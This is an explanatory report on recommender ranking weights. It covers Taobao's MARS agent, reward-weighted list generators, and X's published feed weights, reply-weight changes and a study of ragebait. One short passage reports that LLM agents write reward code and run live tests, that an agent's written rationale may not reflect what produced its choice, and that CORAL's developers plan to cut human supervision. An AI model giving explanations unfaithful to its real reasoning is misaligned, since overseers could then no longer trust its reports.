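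Suppose two products cost the same. Product A has a 4% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a purchase after a click, and product B has 6% and 3%. B's click chance is 1.5 times A's, and A's purchase chance is about 1.67 times B's, so B ranks first when 1.5^a is greater than 1.67, or when a is above about 1.26. At the default of 1.13, A ranks first.

The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum of logarithms, with the exponents as weights. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *DCEO* that Taobao's search ranking uses this form. They kept the existing weights unchanged and added one learned term, which blends selected predictions in proportions that vary with the shopper and the search.

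MARS changes the exponents themselves. An AI agent, built on a small language model called Qwen3-0.6B, reads a description of a shopper's recent behaviour and writes out a full configuration for that person in that section of the site. It may move the click exponent from 0.83 to 1.43 in steps of 0.05, which gives 13 possible values. A move from 1.13 to 1.28 would put product B ahead of A. The agent can also do the following:

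- change the other exponents within similar ranges, but never below zero;
- pick three to seven sources of candidates and change how many each supplies by up to 20%;
- choose which click, purchase and re-ranking models to run, and skip some ranking stages altogether.

It writes these configurations in advance, and the live system looks them up, so shoppers never wait for the language model.

Software checks each configuration before storing it and again before using it, and rejects any that names an unknown model or goes outside the permitted ranges. The system then falls back on the last valid version or the production defaults. Staff can switch the agent off for everyone at once. Liu and colleagues describe no human review of individual settings.

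These checks catch invalid settings, but not valid ones that perform badly. The agent's instructions therefore include rules from Taobao's experts, such as raising the purchase exponent for someone who clearly wants to buy, or raising the click exponent and lowering the price exponent for someone who is browsing. The team tested an early version of the agent with and without these rules. Compared with the production settings, the share of visitors who bought something fell by 5.44% in one section and 27% in another without the rules, and rose by 1.57% and 0.20% with them. In both versions, more than 99% of requests used a configuration that had passed every check.

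The finished agent did much better. Two-week tests compared it with the usual settings in each of five sections, and the largest gains were 5.22% in the share of visitors who bought something and 7.34% in the value of sales. These are much bigger than the gains at YouTube or Kuaishou, but the agent changed the candidates, the models and the exponents together, and the team acknowledges that it can't tell how much each contributed.

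### Weights inside the reward

MARS learned partly from a reward that has hand-set weights of its own. The software ran alternative configurations without showing the results to shoppers, then compared each list with what the person clicked, put in the cart or bought over the next two days. Staff set the formula:

reward = 0.75 × matches in the top ten + 0.15 × quality of the order + 0.10 × value of matched sales

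People buy so rarely that this formula gave a score of zero to 26% of the configurations and tied all the candidates in 52% of requests. For the last stage of training, the team replaced it with a model that predicts clicks and purchases for a whole list, and combined those predictions using another set of weights for each section. The agent is therefore evaluated with different predictors from those that supply the ranking score it adjusts.

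Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, show the same move in its plainest form. They work at Credit Karma, a personal finance service owned by Intuit, and their system arranges a short list of items that earlier stages have chosen. A reward model scores whole lists:

reward = sum over positions of P(person reaches the position) × (w₁ × value₁ + … + wₖ × valueₖ)

The values are predicted outcomes such as watch time and likes, and the weights are "manually specified" business priorities. A second network, the generator, then learns to produce lists that earn high rewards. Only the generator runs in the live system.

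Suppose half the people who see the first video go on to the second. Video X has an expected 30 seconds of viewing and a 1% chance of a like, and video Y has 24 seconds and 4%. With one point per second and 100 per like, X is worth 31 and Y 28, so the order X, Y has a reward of 31 + 14 = 45 and the order Y, X has 43.5. If staff raise the like weight to 300, the values become 33 and 36, and Y, X has the higher reward, 52.5 to 51. But the feed stays the same until someone retrains the generator, because its learned parameters still reflect the old weight. Even after retraining, the generator may follow the reward only approximately. In an ordinary value model, the new weight would apply to the next request.

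Yan and Li tested the system only on recorded data from two public datasets, with all weights equal. The experiments therefore show that a generator can learn from such a reward, but they didn't test what happens to a live feed when staff change the priorities.

YouTube has also begun to use AI agents to rewrite the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that propose changes to the ranker. Four of its authors also worked on the Learned Ranking Function. One agent searches viewing records for patterns, such as longer watch time for videos that people share, and then rewrites the code that defines the reward. Another picks which proposals go to live tests and when to stop a test. Staff give the agents a list of metrics in order of importance and set limits on others, such as a rise of no more than 1%.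 YouTube has launched several of the resulting changes.

Across these systems, people keep control of the following:

| Where | Source | Software sets | People set |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Wu and colleagues | How predictions combine, and the weights on secondary objectives | The satisfaction reward, the secondary objectives and their minimums |
| Kuaishou marketplace search | Hong and colleagues | Weights for each request | The formula, the parts of the reward, the rules against extreme weights |
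| Kuaishou video search | Zhou and colleagues | Weights for each person and search | The formula, the range of each weight, the signs of satisfaction |
| Kuaishou recommendations | Kong and colleagues | The whole score at two stages | The strength of each part of the training |
| Taobao search | Zhang and colleagues | One added term | The older weights, the long-term goal |
| Taobao shopping sections | Liu and colleagues | Exponents, candidate sources, models | The formula, defaults and ranges, the reward, the expert rules |
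| Credit Karma | Yan and Li | The order of the list | The business weights in the reward |

### Steering through a reward

When staff steer a ranking system through a reward, the mix of content can change in ways nobody intended. Kong and colleagues found this with long videos, which collect more watch time simply because they are long. In a version of UniRec without a safeguard, the networks learned to favor long videos as a group, and the final ranking promoted videos of five minutes or more 25% above the baseline. The team then added a training term that compares each video only with others of similar length, and the excess fell to 3.2%. This fix worked because the engineers had noticed the problem and identified the attribute behind it, so it wouldn't help with an attribute nobody had thought to measure. Wu and colleagues report changes in YouTube's metrics but not which kinds of video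 rose or fell, so we can't tell from their results whether the mix changed as staff intended.

Whether people are better off depends on the reward, and most rewards here are proxies. Zhang and colleagues point out that a signal can predict long-term value without producing it. Keen shoppers may click and spend a lot, but getting everyone to click more won't necessarily make them spend more. Their software therefore looks for a blend of predictions that would increase later spending if the ranking raised the blend by a small percentage. A second model estimates that effect. In a 41-day live test, the method raised the value of sales by 0.36% over the company's usual sales-based signal. This is a sound way to pick a proxy for spending, but it is less useful to a company that wants people to be glad they visited, because the only data on that for training the second model comes from surveys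 that few people answer.

How well engineers can predict and explain results depends largely on what the software replaced. When it sets weights for each request, an engineer can still print them and see why one product ranked above another, but not why a particular shopper got those weights. A network like UniRec's has no such weights to print.

The agents explain their settings in words. Each MARS configuration comes with a few sentences on the shopper's behaviour and the reasons for the settings. In *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini agents tune the weights of Google's Discover feed and attach a hypothesis to each proposal. One agent proposes settings, a second rejects poor ones, a third runs A/B tests, and others then record what was learned for the next round. Engineers can read these notes far more easily than a neural network. But a language model wrote them,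 and its stated reason for choosing 1.28 over 1.13 may not be what led it to that number. The live test can show that the setting worked without confirming the reason.

Staff will probably read fewer of these notes as the number of tests grows. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language-model agent that adjusts the live controls of two large social platforms, measures the results and tries again. People still supervise the agent, but its developers plan to build stronger automatic safeguards next so that they can reduce that supervision.

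## X's published weights in 2023 and 2026

X still combines its predictions with a plain weighted sum. It published the feed's weights in 2023, when it was called Twitter, and again in August 2026, so outsiders can see what staff changed over three years. Within a day of the second release, people were misreading the weights, because a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the usual size of the prediction it multiplies.

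### How the weights became public

In March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The code had a named setting for each weight, which staff could change without installing new software. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an outside analysis, found that the published settings held only placeholder zeros. Twitter listed the real values separately, in notes on its ranking model. Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The company had already changed the weights file once by the time he wrote. Messing was more sceptical in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. He saw no sign that the code was fake, but he called it "highly redacted"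 and doubted that people could learn much from it.

X replaced that system and published new code on January 20, 2026, promising monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The 2023 ranker relied on hundreds of inputs designed by staff. The new one uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 model made by Musk's company xAI. It uses a person's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what they will do with each candidate post. Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November, Social Media Today reported.

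The January code contained the formula without the weights. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, this left it unclear why X displays certain posts so prominently. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, said that earlier versions had directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. A transformer trained on people's behaviour could have similar preferences without any line of code that shows them.

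In July 2026 Musk went further, promising that once staff had checked for security holes, X would publish all of its code and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

The August 13 release made X's published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main additions as the weights in use, the filters that hide posts, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking network.

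### The two sets of weights

The 2026 values below are from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and the 2023 values are from Twitter's notes. A dash means that year's list had no such item.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
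| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Share in another way | – | 2 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Click on the post | 11 if a like or reply follows, 10 if the person stays two minutes | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | – | 0.2 |
| Visit the author's profile | 12 if a like or reply follows | 0 |
| Expand a photo, open a video, or click on a quoted post | – | 0.05 each |
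| Watch a video | 0.005 for at least half | 0.05 for a "quality view" |
| Each second spent on the post | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for this, a mute or a block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | included above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | included above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A like has the same weight in both years. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* points out that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023. In August 2026 it counted ten times as much. The weight of a report went from 738 times that of a like to 468 times.

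These changes don't show that X came to care less about replies or reports, because the company had also replaced the network that makes the predictions. If the new network's reply estimates were higher, a weight of 5 could have as much influence as 13.5 had before. X also changed what it predicts. The 2023 system predicted a visit to the author's profile followed by a like or reply, while the 2026 system predicts a profile visit alone and gives it no weight.

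The smallest weight above zero, 0.004 for predicted viewing time, may be one of the most influential. If the network predicts that someone will spend 10 seconds on a post, and the prediction enters the sum in seconds, viewing time adds 10 × 0.004 = 0.04 to the score. A 5% chance of a like adds only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the August code step by step and calculates that 125 seconds of viewing contributes as much as a like predicted with certainty. It cautions that this is arithmetic on the coefficients, and that the real contribution depends on how X scales the prediction.

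### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

People on X soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post." On August 14, the day after the release, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct this reading.

The formula never counts the likes or reports that a post has received. It multiplies each weight by the chance that one particular viewer will take the action. Suppose the network gives some viewer a 0.05 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it. (Both figures are invented.)

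like term = 0.5 × 0.05 = +0.025

report term = −234 × 0.0001 = −0.0234

The two terms sum to +0.0016, so for this viewer a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report offsets almost all of a one-in-twenty chance of a like. If the report weight were −5, its term would be −0.0005 and would hardly ever affect the order of the feed.

When someone reports a post, X doesn't directly subtract anything from its score, but the report can change the network's later predictions. X's engineers write that a report mostly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and that it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Antipov explains that a group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it all at once shouldn't have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that organised reporting could still affect moderation and other systems outside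 the formula.

The figure of 468 is the rate at which the ranker trades expected likes against expected reports when it chooses between posts, although it is wrong as the penalty for a report that has already happened. Suppose X shows the post 10,000 times to viewers like the one above. If the predictions are accurate, X should expect 500 likes and one report, and the scores add up to 250 − 234 = 16. The expected report subtracts as much as 468 expected likes would add.

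### Weights that make up for rarity

X chose such a large number partly because reports are rare. According to a comment in its code, the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. Twitter had followed the same principle in 2023. Its engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the score on average, then "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics".

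If the average probability of a like is p, the average like term is 0.5p. Reports are over a thousand times rarer, so their average term has a magnitude below 234 × p/1,000 = 0.234p. So even with a weight of −234, reports have less than half the average influence of likes. The post in the example was riskier than most because its chance of a report was only 500 times smaller than its chance of a like.

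The same reasoning applies to the largest positive weight, the 20 points for copying a link. If people copy links 40 times less often than they like posts, the two actions contribute equally on average. If they copy links 400 times less often, copying contributes a tenth as much as liking. X hasn't published how often people copy links, so readers can't tell from the table which action most influences the feed. Foreground Digital advises people to make posts that others will forward, calling this "the whole game". That may be good advice for one post, since a higher chance of a copied link always raises its score, but the weight of 20 isn't enough to conclude that forwarding matters most.

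Large weights also magnify small errors in the predictions. Suppose the true chance of a report is 0.0001 and the network estimates 0.0002. The report term doubles to −0.0468 and the total falls from +0.0016 to −0.0218. That error lowers the score as much as a drop of nearly five percentage points in the chance of a like. The network's estimates for rare actions are likely to be among its least reliable because it has few examples of them to learn from.

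### What happens after the sum

X adjusts the scores in five steps after adding up the terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives them in this order:

1. A post with a negative total gets a tiny positive score instead. It stays below every post with a better total, and the bad posts keep their order.
2. X can lift one little-seen post to around the 15th or 16th place. The post must have fewer than 1,000 views, and its author fewer than 1,000 followers.
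3. Further posts by the same author keep only part of their score: 62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third, about 34% for the fourth, and never less than 25%.
4. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the person does follow.
5. Software picks a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts, balancing high scores against similarity to the other posts, and then puts the chosen ones back in order of score.

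The first step makes every score positive so that the 0.75 discount in the fourth step always lowers a post's score. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it, so a stranger's post at −0.04 would move up to −0.03 and rank above a friend's post that also scored −0.04.

The percentages in the third step follow a simple rule. If n posts by the same author already rank higher, the next one keeps

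0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

of its score. Say someone follows a busy author whose three new posts score 0.060, 0.058 and 0.055, and X has also found a stranger's post that scores 0.050. The author's posts end up at 0.060, 0.036 and 0.024. The stranger's post drops to 0.0375, which is enough for second place. Before the adjustments it was last.

Some settings vary with the kind of post. X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by friends who follow each other. Foreground Digital lists a stronger discount of 0.5 for some posts from outside a person's network that X selects by topic. Antipov notes that parts of the boost for little-known authors depend on which test group a person is in, so X may apply different settings to two people on the same day.

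Filters can still exclude a post, whatever the weights. X applies one set of rules to posts by accounts the person follows and a stricter set, with 26 more checks, to posts by strangers. One of the stricter checks uses a spam detector tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which means it also flags more innocent posts. An author's followers may therefore keep seeing a post that X has stopped recommending to anyone else.

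X removes filtered posts from the ranking, which avoids the problem Facebook had when it halved the scores of harmful posts and some scores were too high for halving to matter. X's scores are also more limited, because no probability can exceed 1 and the positive weights on actions in the table add up to about 43.

### What outsiders can check

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run some of the systems, "like the ranker and the score", outside the company. In May X had released a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes, with two transformer layers. In August it added the training code for the full design, along with artificial data and reduced versions that run without X's own computers.

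X has not published the trained network that ranks the live feed, the prompts for the AI classifiers that label posts, or some of its rules. Outsiders can put invented predictions into the formula and see which post ranks higher, but they can't see what the live network would predict for a real person and post. In the example above, the weights are public but the predictions, 0.05 and 0.0001, are not.

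Researchers had called the January release a redacted version (Çelebi, 2026, *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*). Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told Engadget that it gave a pretence of transparency and that nobody could use it for real auditing. The August release addresses part of this criticism, because outsiders now have the weights and most of the steps around them, and they could correct the 468 error by reading the code. It doesn't address his complaint about the opaque network. Publishing the trained network wouldn't either, though people could then test it on their own examples.

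Some Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can tell whether the site runs the published code. One expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. The outside review that Musk promised in July would address this objection if reviewers could see the settings in use as well as the code.

X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a file of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. A writer who has lost readers can check for a spam label, but the labels don't include the predicted chance that strangers will mute the writer, which could lower their reach just as much.

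### What European law requires

X published its ranking weights, which Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't require. The act has covered the largest platforms since August 2023 and most others since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and explain any options people have to change the parameters.

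Platforms have mostly responded to the duty with general descriptions. Meta's and YouTube's public pages, for example, leave out the weights, so readers can't tell how many likes a comment is worth.

X's code gives exact weights, but people can't interpret them without knowing how common each action is, as the 468 error showed. Multiplying each weight by the average prediction for that action would give the action's usual share of the score, which is closer to what most people mean by relative importance. X has disclosed one such comparison, between reports and likes. X could publish the rest in a short table without revealing its network or anyone's data.

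European regulators can see more than the public because the Digital Services Act lets them demand explanations of how a platform designs and tests its recommender. In January 2025, the European Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it. A year later, the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of the switch to a Grok-based ranker.

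### Changes since August

X has kept updating the code. In early December Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, described one that touched 211 files. He reports these weights for a predicted "not interested" response:

| Release | Weight |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
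| Early December | −55.72 |

The first two increases are exactly 10% each, which looks like a person's decision to raise the setting slightly as a test. Mick's December values for a like (0.708) and a click (0.274) look more like the output of an automated search, though nobody outside X can be sure of either explanation.

The penalty for a "not interested" response has grown by 29% since August, but the weight on a like has grown by 42%, so one expected "not interested" response now offsets about 79 expected likes, down from 86. The penalty has become heavier relative to a share by direct message, which still has a weight of 5. Whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts thus depends on which other responses those posts are expected to get. The report weight hasn't changed, so one expected report now offsets about 331 expected likes, and the well-known figure of 468 is out of date.

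X has also built a way to remove terms from the sum for particular posts. Its spam checker labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. In X's description, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." TikTok had a similar penalty for videos that ask for likes. Mick found that X's system now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates. He bets that the rule is in force, but he couldn't confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code.

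Musk announced two changes to the recommender on October 20, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it. The effect on people's feeds is uncertain, but better predictions could change them even if every published weight stayed the same.

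### Steering at X

The published settings are the most reliable guide to the mix of posts when they act on something X knows for certain. X knows whether a person follows an account, so a discount of 0.75 must lower posts from accounts the person doesn't follow relative to original posts from accounts they do, at least until the final reshuffle. The effect of a weight on a prediction is much harder to foresee. The four increases in the "not interested" weight may mean that the earlier increases didn't remove enough unwanted posts, or that the network's estimates kept changing and staff had to adjust the weight in response. Outsiders would need to see which posts rose and fell after each release to know which explanation is right.

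The weights also do not show whether people are better off. Twitter's engineers wrote in 2023 that they adjusted the weights to improve the platform's metrics, which may or may not track what users would want on reflection. The heavy penalties for mutes and reports protect people from some posts they would dislike. The move towards predicted reading time replaces one proxy with another, since people also finish posts that annoy them.

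X's network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the terms in a post's score don't depend on what else is in the batch. Engineers can therefore trace an individual ranking back to the network's predictions, but they can't trace the predictions any further. Outsiders can't see the terms for a live post.

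## X's reply weight and posts that provoke anger

X's ranker makes a single prediction for all replies, from jokes between friends to insults to strangers. A study of American users in 2024 suggests that this helped fill their feeds with posts at odds with their values. The study's data are public. In July 2026, X raised the reply weight for posts by friends. Its former head of product says this cut "ragebait" (posts that provoke angry responses) by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%, but X has released no data to support the claim.

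### Comparing people's values with their feeds

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 Americans who were using X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants rated their own values and installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. The researchers used a standard list of 19 values from psychology, including caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

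For posts by accounts each person followed, the researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered promotion into the For You feed. The ranker gave the largest boost to posts about tradition, security and following rules (a coefficient of 0.133) and a smaller one to posts about openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts about personal success and power (−0.036) and posts about caring for other people or nature (−0.054).

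To compare these results with people's own values, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n values, where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, security, tradition, achievement, and the feed promotes them in the order security, tradition, achievement, caring. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The feed puts this person's most important value last but keeps the other three in the same order relative to each other.

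The average for the ranker's promotions was −0.150, so this example is a little worse than the typical result. The study found the following averages for each party:

| What the researchers compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values people thought it promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
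| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but among those accounts' posts, the ranker favoured the ones that fitted their values less well. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats. In a second, preregistered study, the figure was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

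The researchers appear to have estimated one set of promoted values for all users. If so, the party gap arose because Republicans' values were closer to that set. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that X treated Democrats differently.

### How a few replies could change a feed

People's likes and reposts matched their values, so replies are the most likely reason the feed promoted posts that provoke anger. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions the researchers recorded, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

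Suppose 68 of every 1,000 interactions with posts are replies. At 13.5 points each, the replies contribute 918 points. If the other 932 interactions are all likes, at 0.5 points each, they contribute 466, so replies supply about two thirds of the total. If they are all reposts, at 1 point each, replies still supply about half. The ranker adds up predictions instead of past interactions, but accurate predictions would give similar proportions. The calculation leaves out the separate weight of 75 for replies that the post's author responds to.

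Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop that starts when someone replies to object to a post that offends them. The network learns to predict more replies from that person to similar posts, and the large weight on replies gives those posts high scores. The person then sees more of them and replies to some. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with posts sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms misread all of it as a wish for more.

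The study found that only replies went against people's values, and only among Democrats, so it doesn't support the same article's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

### What the study can't show

The researchers recorded what X showed people without changing it, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their explanation causally. X could check it directly with an ordinary A/B test that gives randomly chosen users a lower reply weight and measures whether the posts they see better match their values.

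The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, so if the 6.8% refers to these, the result rests on about 65 replies. They recorded the interactions in the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so these replies can't have caused the rankings. At best they show the habits the network had already learned from. People can also reply only to posts they see, so a feed full of disagreeable posts would produce disagreeable replies even if it had become that way for some other reason.

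The party gap may have other causes. Ziv Epstein, the study's lead author, told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The study also found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all users fitted Republican values better than Democratic ones, so a ranker that favoured generally popular posts could produce a party gap even without angry replies from Democrats. The 27-to-1 ratio dates from 2023, and X hasn't published the weights it used in autumn 2024.

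The headline's "ragebait" goes beyond the study, which measured the values in posts, not their anger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) examined anger directly by comparing Twitter's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The political posts that the ranker selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them. This is better evidence that the ranker promoted angry posts, but the comparison covers the whole ranker, so it can't isolate the effect of the reply weight.

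### One weight for friendly and hostile replies

Even a perfectly accurate reply predictor would have this problem. The chance of a reply is the chance of a friendly reply plus the chance of a hostile one, so

w × P(reply) = w × P(friendly reply) + w × P(hostile reply)

X has only one reply button, so any weight on replies applies equally to angry and friendly ones. Facebook could set the weight of its angry reaction to zero because people pressed a separate button for it. In 2023, X also predicted whether a post's author would engage with a reply, but this didn't solve the problem, since people who are arguing also answer each other.

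Suppose someone on X follows a politician they can't stand and two friends. One friend posts a holiday photo, with a 10% chance of a like from this person and a 0.4% chance of a reply. The other asks for advice about moving house, with a 1% chance of a like and a 1.2% chance of a reply. The politician's post has a 0.5% chance of a like and a 1.2% chance of a reply, which would almost certainly be angry. Counting only likes (at 0.5) and replies, the scores are:

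| Post | Reply weight 13.5 | Reply weight 5 | 5, or 20 for friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| Friend's question | 0.167 | 0.065 | 0.245 |
| Politician's post | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

At the 2023 reply weight of 13.5, the politician's post scores well above the photo. Cutting the weight to 5 puts the photo first, but also moves it above the friend's question, which this person would have enjoyed answering. The question and the politician's post score almost the same at any reply weight because this person is equally likely to reply to either.

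X could train separate predictors for friendly and hostile replies, using software to label past replies, but the software would have to tell banter from abuse in many languages. Or X could keep one predictor and vary the weight according to something it already knows about the two accounts, as it did in July 2026 (the last column).

Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people teach the system what they don't want. If the person above had a 0.1% chance of marking the politician's post "not interested", the August 2026 weight of −43.2 would lower the post's score by about 0.043, to 0.019. But if someone argues with posts and never marks them "not interested", the network has only their replies to learn from.

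### The change of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the accounts that they follow and that follow them back. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Bier said staff had noticed this information was "missing from the algo", so friends appeared less often in people's replies, which had begun to feel "more like a battleground" full of strangers. Hutchinson found it odd that X needed a special rule to do this, since following someone is a clear request to see their posts.

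The announcement didn't mention ragebait. Bier brought it up in August, in response to coverage of Epstein and colleagues' study. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote on X, adding that the company had known angry replies led people to see more of the same. He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts the month before. His statement is useful support for the researchers' explanation because he had led the product and was admitting to a flaw in it.

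The boost in the published code is fourfold, not fifteenfold. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the rule in the August 13 release and finds that X adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5, making it 20. *X published the real rules of reach* gives the same figures, and Mick still listed 20 points for a reply between mutuals in December. A fifteenfold boost would make the weight 75, and the friend's question in the example would score 0.905 instead of 0.245.

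Bier probably turned "plus 15" into "15 times". X might instead have used a larger number in July and reduced it before releasing the code, but Bier commented a few days after the release and didn't mention a reduction.

Even the fourfold figure applies only to the reply term on original posts, so friends' replies and reposts get no bonus. In the example, the friend's question rises to 3.8 times its old score and the photo to 1.9 times. A friend's post that is unlikely to get replies gains almost nothing.

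The bonus doesn't depend on what a reply is likely to say. If a relative who follows the person back posts a political rant with a 1.2% chance of a furious reply, the rant gets the same 0.24 points for replies as the question about moving house. A mutual follow is a rough sign that a reply will be friendly, and probably a good way to tell friends from politicians and celebrities, who follow few people back.

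### Did ragebait fall by 90%?

Bier, who had overseen the change, said it "reduced ragebait by [an] order of magnitude" while answering criticism of the product. In the statement as 404 Media quotes it, he doesn't define ragebait, say whether X counted posts, views or replies, or mention a comparison group or the period measured.

The figure is possible. According to Social Media Today, the average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day, so a few extra posts from friends can displace a large share of any other kind. If 10 of someone's 30 daily posts were ragebait, nine of them would have to be removed to match the figure. The feedback loop could help by running in reverse, because people who see fewer infuriating posts send fewer angry replies, and the network then predicts fewer.

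But the bonus leaves the politician's score at 0.063, so the post drops only if friends have written enough posts to rank above it. Someone with few mutuals would notice little difference. YouTube cut recommended viewing of borderline videos by 70% using a model trained to recognise them, and it would be surprising if X had done better on average with a rule that doesn't identify ragebait. X may also have changed other things at about the same time. Its base reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5 at some point between 2023 and August 2026, and a cut during July would also have reduced ragebait.

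404 Media also reports that Bier confirmed X had once set its algorithm to favour replies, but said this was "no longer true". In the August code, a predicted reply to a post by someone who isn't a mutual still counts ten times as much as a predicted like. For a mutual's original post, it counts 40 times as much, compared with 27 times in 2023.

Epstein and colleagues' data can't settle the matter because the team collected them about a year before X moved to its current transformer-based ranker and almost two years before the bonus for mutuals. The anonymised data are on GitHub, so another team could repeat the study on the current feed and compare the results. There doesn't seem to be any public measurement of this kind from after July 2026.

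### Steering with the reply weight

The bonus must have raised friends' original posts relative to similar posts by other people, because X knows for certain who follows whom. Whether it removed much ragebait depends on the angry replies that remain. Mick found a different approach to those in the December code, a rule, still switched off, that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%. The rule would apply to posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or with far more link clicks than usual. X calls this measure "negativity". It doesn't take replies into account, and it might also lower the scores of breaking news, which people often repost without liking.

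It is harder to judge whether people are better off. Seeing fewer posts that clash with one's values isn't always an improvement, and Epstein told 404 Media that he found the prospect of feeds that only echo people's values "very scary". Users' impressions are also unreliable. On average, participants thought the ranker leaned slightly towards their values when it actually leaned away from them. X's code has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, so the company could ask people, with and without the bonus, whether they were glad to have seen particular posts.

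Anyone who knew that X counted all replies together could have predicted, without understanding the network, that a large reply weight would reward arguments, and Bier says the company was aware of this. But knowing this wasn't enough to predict how many angry replies there would be. The reply term for a single post doesn't help either, because it doesn't distinguish between predicted congratulations and predicted abuse.

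## Experiments that rank feeds by other criteria

Epstein and colleagues only recorded what X showed people. Other researchers have changed what people see without the companies' help. Some paid people to switch to a chronological feed, some wrote browser extensions that rearrange posts before they appear on screen, and some built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X where anyone can create a feed.

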